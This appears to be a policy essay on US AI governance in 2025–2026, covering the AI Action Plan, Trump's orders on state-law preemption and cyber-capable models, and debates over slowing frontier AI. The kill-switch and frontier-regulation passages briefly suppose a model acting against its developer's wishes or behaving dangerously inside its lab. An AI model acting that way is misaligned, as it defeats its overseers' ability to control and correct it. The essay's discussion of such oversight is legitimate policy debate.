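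In a financial audit, an outside firm checks a company's accounts against common standards and gives an opinion that investors can rely on. The AI Action Plan instead proposed that CAISI test models with developers' cooperation, that agencies evaluate the systems they use, and that NIST work on better methods of measurement. Better methods would help auditors, but developers would not have to hire auditors or give them access to models. Bailey may have attributed his guest's proposal to the government.

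Bailey accurately describes the plan as "nearly silent" on child safety. The plan mentions the Take It Down Act, a law against non-consensual sexual deepfakes that Trump had already signed, and proposes a good deal on AI education, but nothing on how chatbots and AI companions affect children. In his AEI post, Bailey suggested setting up sandboxes in education and child development that would also be used to check for harm to children's well-being and social connections.

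The panelists called the plan "bullish" and "directionally right," but they doubted, with good reason, that agencies had the staff, organization and money to carry it out. Raj Korpan argued in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* that the administration was gutting the National Science Foundation while giving it sweeping new duties. The foundation was still central to the plan in January 2026, when the House Science Committee (2026) listed it among the relevant agencies for a hearing. The plan had proposed recruiting leading AI researchers and lending specialists from one agency to another. Lending can ease a temporary shortage, but it does not increase the total number of specialists in government.

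### Rosen's two cheers

Michael Rosen responded later and more broadly. In *Two cheers for Trump's AI action plan*, published in the Washington Examiner on 22 August 2025, he called the plan "mostly" a triumph. He welcomed it as a break with Biden's order and the European Union's AI Act. He also thought its measures for workers were clear and compelling, a much more favorable view than Kinder's.

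Rosen was most enthusiastic about a clause on state laws, under which agencies that hand out discretionary money for AI would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The AI Action Plan also says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. Rosen considered the clause a justified warning to states such as California, where only Governor Gavin Newsom's veto had stopped Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models.

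The veto is an odd argument for federal pressure, since the state rejected a strict bill by itself. The clause also lacks a test for distinguishing prudent laws from burdensome ones, so a state could not know in advance which laws would cost it money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) that the clause revived parts of a moratorium on state AI regulation that the Senate had just rejected 99 to 1. That comparison goes too far, because a state could keep its laws if it accepted the loss of some federal grants.

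A companion recommendation asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wrote that the commission's authority over telecommunications was unlikely to support any broad preemption of state AI laws. Trump tried a more direct approach in his December 2025 order.

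### Ideological bias

Rosen also approved of the demand for AI systems free of ideological bias. He cited examples from both political directions, noting that Google's Gemini had generated pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings and that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced antisemitic posts under the name "MechaHitler." He acknowledged that preventing such output while protecting free expression would be difficult, but believed the White House was trying to find a balance.

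He did not mention that the AI Action Plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework. Deleting particular subjects from technical guidance is itself a political choice, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for neutrality.

The AI Action Plan calls for the government to contract only with developers whose systems are objective, a condition that could cover everything a company makes. The companion order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is narrower. In it, Trump applied the requirement to the models that agencies buy and wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models in the private marketplace. But companies often sell much the same model to everyone, so a condition on federal purchases can still affect what the public uses.

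Other advocates of light regulation were less comfortable than Rosen. R Street's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* warns of government overreach that could undo much of the good in the Action Plan. In December 2025, the budget office issued instructions for carrying out the order. Agencies must now decide whether a model meets two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality," before they buy it, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). Developers could lose federal contracts if their models fall short, which depends heavily on how officials interpret the two principles.

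### Copyright and worst-case risks

Copyright was one of two reasons Rosen withheld his third cheer. Newspapers, writers and artists had sued AI developers for training models on their work without permission, but the Action Plan mentioned intellectual property only as something AI companies needed to protect from theft. At the summit where he presented the plan, Trump said developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. Rosen preferred to let the courts settle the dispute first. He asked only for a general statement that copyright matters and that the government must balance it against innovation, which would have reassured creators a little without changing their legal position.

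His other reason was the danger of catastrophe, which he considered very slim but "nontrivial." He wrote that the plan was distressingly terse about managing AI's risks. He wanted it to feature voluntary industry groups such as the Partnership on AI, and he wanted companies to build some form of "kill switch" into their products.

It is unfair to call the plan terse on biological weapons. The AI Action Plan recommended that every institution with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check both the sequences ordered and the customer's identity. Biden had also tied screening to federal research money, but Trump's advisers wanted to enforce the requirement instead of trusting institutions to certify their own compliance. They also proposed that suppliers share data, so that a customer turned away by one company could not order from another. These measures would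 help even if dangerous advice came from a foreign or open-weight model, because the person who received it would still need the DNA. They would do nothing about a model that acted against its developer's wishes.

The Action Plan recommended no shutdown mechanism, an omission Rosen criticized. A developer can already shut down a model that runs only on its own servers by turning them off. The difficult cases are stolen models and open-weight models running on other people's machines. Rosen cited a 2024 paper by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, who suggested that modified chips could prove to a regulator that they were operating legitimately and stop working if they were not. The location checks in the Action Plan would use related technology, but only to find smuggled chips.

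Such a switch would give officials far more power over private companies than Biden's reporting requirement did, yet Rosen had called the mechanisms of Biden's order "over-the-top." He was also glad that Newsom had vetoed Senate Bill 1047, even though it would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely.

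## AEI on later Trump orders covering state laws and model testing

The Action Plan let agencies withhold some AI funding from states with burdensome rules. Trump went much further on 11 December 2025, when he signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Federal Register published five days later. He wanted one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of fifty state ones, and he told several agencies to act against state laws until Congress passed it.

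### The December 2025 order

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any law that makes models alter truthful outputs, and any that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Trump singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination," which he said might make models produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

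A state on the list could lose federal funding. Commerce would, as far as the law allowed, deny it the money in a federal broadband program that was not for building networks. Other agencies would consider limiting discretionary grants to states that had no such laws or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce those laws during the grant period.

Trump also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules. He directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' outputs.

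Finally, the president's advisers had to draft a bill for Congress. The bill could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, most state laws on data centers, or a state's rules for its own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the bill, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from putting one on its list.

### Why the order cannot preempt state law by itself

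Under the Constitution, acts of Congress, treaties and regulations that Congress has authorized override state law, but a president's policy preferences do not. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) points out that the Constitution does not let a president preempt state AI rules by executive order, and that Congress has not delegated that power.

Congress had declined twice. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium 99 to 1, and Congress later left a similar measure out of the annual defense bill. Trump therefore had to rely on lawsuits, grants and agency proceedings, all of which depend on existing laws.

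The lawsuits rest partly on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. In a commentary on a draft of the order, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says that a state law burdening outside developers while exempting the state's own would probably be unconstitutional. But LawAI expects the laws that Trump named, and the best-known state laws on frontier safety, to survive. The task force can also argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, but Trump had frozen Biden's draft reporting rule, so there was no federal reporting rule for a state rule to contradict.

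The threat to broadband money has a similar weakness. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, put the sum at an estimated $21 billion. Congress set up the program to extend internet service, and the statute never mentions AI. Courts expect Congress to state clearly any conditions on grants to states, so Commerce would struggle to add its own condition about AI laws.

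By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. Pillsbury also described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily preempt some state laws, which Trump's order could not do.

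AEI's scholars seem to have published little about this order, but some of their earlier arguments apply to it. Michael Rosen had welcomed the Action Plan's milder clause on state funding. Will Rinehart's argument about real options gives a state legislature a reason to wait, but it does not settle whether the federal government should stop a state that wants to act. Different rules in different states would produce some of the information Rinehart wants regulators to have before they commit. But companies would have to comply with all of those rules at once, and this burden, as Trump's order says, is heaviest for start-ups.

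### The June 2026 order

Trump's next major order on AI concerned models that can find and exploit flaws in software. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and required them to set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model," and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defense of military networks, decides which models qualify.

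Within the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days therefore end when these partners get the model, which may be well before its public release.

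This sequence is meant to give defenders a head start. A model that is good at finding flaws can help a bank or a power company fix its systems, or help a criminal break into them. Trump wanted agencies to make such models available, where appropriate, to organizations that could not easily protect themselves, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. He also ordered a clearinghouse to check the flaws that people find and coordinate repairs.

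Trump added that nothing in this section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause prevents officials from citing the section as grounds for a licensing system, but it does not bind Congress, and a later president could delete it. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much it sets up, including the benchmark and the review window. Adam Thierer's 2023 warning about voluntary guidelines becoming binding rules applies to Trump's framework too, although Trump, unlike Biden, disclaimed a mandate.

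### The June order and the Biden order compared

| | Biden order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | Voluntary participation |
| Trigger | Amount of computation used in training | Cyber capability on a classified benchmark |
| What the government sees | Training plans, security measures, ownership of weights, red-team results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
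| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | The president's general authority, with no specific statute named |

The last row follows from the first, because Biden needed a statute to compel private companies to report, while Trump could instruct his own officials and invite companies to cooperate without one. Trump's order is therefore much safer in court, but developers can decline to cooperate without breaking any rule.

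Measured capability is a better guide to danger than the amount of computation used in training, because a small, efficient model could be better at breaking into computers than a very large one. But Biden's computation trigger could alert the government earlier, while a model was still in training. The June order is also narrower, because its benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that was dangerously good at designing pathogens could still fall outside the definition.

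Trump's officials may nevertheless learn more about a given model than Biden's did, because the NSA can run tests itself, while Biden's officials received the developer's account of its own tests. Turner Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, recalls that Trump had called the demand for safety-test results one of Biden's "radical practices." A developer that joins the new framework gives the government the model itself, but does not have to disclose what it plans to train next or how it protects the weights from theft.

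### Pethokoukis on China

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May. Pethokoukis (2026) wrote about it the day before in a newsletter titled *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*. He asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company, perhaps Alibaba, Tencent or a then mysterious DeepSeek, had unveiled the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. In that world, he wrote, "We get social media, and Communist China gets 'humanity's last invention.'" He considered this comparison relevant whether Washington was writing rules for frontier models or dealing with AI's other harms.

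Trump gave similar reasons, telling reporters that he disliked parts of the order and thought it would get in the way of America's lead over China. Lawfare reported that the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump signed twelve days later.

The thought experiment is persuasive about why the American lead matters, since few people in Washington would have been calm about a Chinese ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence that a particular rule would end that lead. Thirty days is between 4 and 8 percent of the one or two years that Pethokoukis imagined. It would matter more if the real lead were only a few months, but a developer could avoid any delay by letting the NSA test a model while finishing its own tests. Concern about China is also a reason to want the tests, because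 if a Chinese laboratory is likely to build a similar model soon, American banks and utilities have only a short time to repair their systems.

Pethokoukis had written elsewhere that month that AI needed a "report card" and not a "permission slip," and the order came close to that. The main difference is that the NSA's assessment is classified, so customers and investors cannot read it.

AEI reactions to the signed order appear to be few. In August, AEI technology policy scholar Shane Tews discussed the government's role in the pace of AI with Thierer and Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech on the R Street Institute podcast *AI Governance and Open Models*. In November, former Republican senator Phil Gramm and Brian Gross returned to the subject of national leadership in AEI's *American Exceptionalism Will Win AI*. They credited America's technological edge to economic freedom, competitive markets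 and the world's best talent, and argued for strengthening that system.

### Howell on a slowdown and on the industries that use AI

In September 2026, the AI industry raised the question of how fast AI should be developed. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) gathered experts' assessments of new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Less than two weeks later, Bronwyn Howell (2026) told AI leaders in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* to look for solutions within their own companies instead of passing the problem to politicians.

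Howell has a good point about responsibility. A chief executive who thinks a model is too dangerous can delay it, or move staff from building models to testing them, without any new law. Her doubts about regulation go back further. Pethokoukis introduced the policy debate as "a guessing game on all sides" in *Regulating AI*, his discussion with Howell for AEI (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024). Howell developed the idea in a report that HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes. She distinguishes risk, where people can list the possible outcomes and estimate their chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. She argues that rules built on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can forecast, and that "some harm is inevitable" while society learns how to use a new technology. She prefers rules for specific uses to general ones.

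Howell (2026) returns to that preference in her article of 4 December, *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, which argues that AI applications are already in wide use and create vulnerabilities as well as opportunities. She concludes that managing the risks in every industry that uses AI matters as much as managing frontier models, and that developers neither can nor should do it all. Her argument is convincing for most everyday harms. The same model might draft advertisements for a shop and summarize patient records for a hospital, where a mistake could kill someone. The hospital and its regulators know far more about that danger than the developer does. Stricter rules for the next frontier model would also not affect the models that hospitals and banks already use.

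Howell's preference for specific rules is somewhat at odds with the December 2025 order, which targeted state laws whether they governed developers or users. States regulate much of insurance, for example, and the Colorado law that Trump criticized covered the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and insurance. But she might not like that law either, because it put many industries under one general statute.

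### The case for binding rules on frontier developers

Some dangers arise before any industry uses a model. Thieves can steal its weights, it can behave dangerously inside the company that built it, and the company can use it to build a stronger model. A hospital regulator cannot address these dangers. Dean Ball, who later worked on the Action Plan at the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a law to address them in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It would apply to large frontier developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. They did not offer it as the only way to regulate AI, and they left narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, to other rules. Howell could accept much of this, since she wrote that risks in other industries matter as much as frontier risks, not more.

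Her September advice is harder to reconcile with binding rules. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, so each might refuse to go first even if it would prefer a general slowdown. Competitors that agreed to hold back products could also violate antitrust law. Tom Wheeler argues in a Brookings article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, that the public needs some assurance that laboratories will decide in the public's interest. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) writes in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order had already set up the framework for a workable system, but faults Trump for not making it mandatory.

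Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined a law that would require frontier laboratories to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and allow evaluators on site. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan a laboratory that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Howell's industry rules would miss this stage of development entirely, because the model may not yet have outside users. A law would also keep a company that acted first from losing ground to its American rivals.

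David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Pethokoukis had raised that worry in 2023. It deserves more weight here than it did against the Biden order, because Amodei runs one of the companies that would help shape the rules, and outside tests and resident evaluators cost more than reports. Limiting the law to the largest developers would protect most newcomers, though not one about to catch up with them. Pethokoukis's argument about China is also stronger against a mandatory wait of two or three months than against a voluntary 30 days, since an American law would not slow Chinese laboratories.

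Anton Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development before long, but complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" or how to enforce it. Amodei's waiting period would start only when a laboratory had a "much stronger" model, so Congress would have to define that phrase and decide who measures it before anyone could apply the rule.
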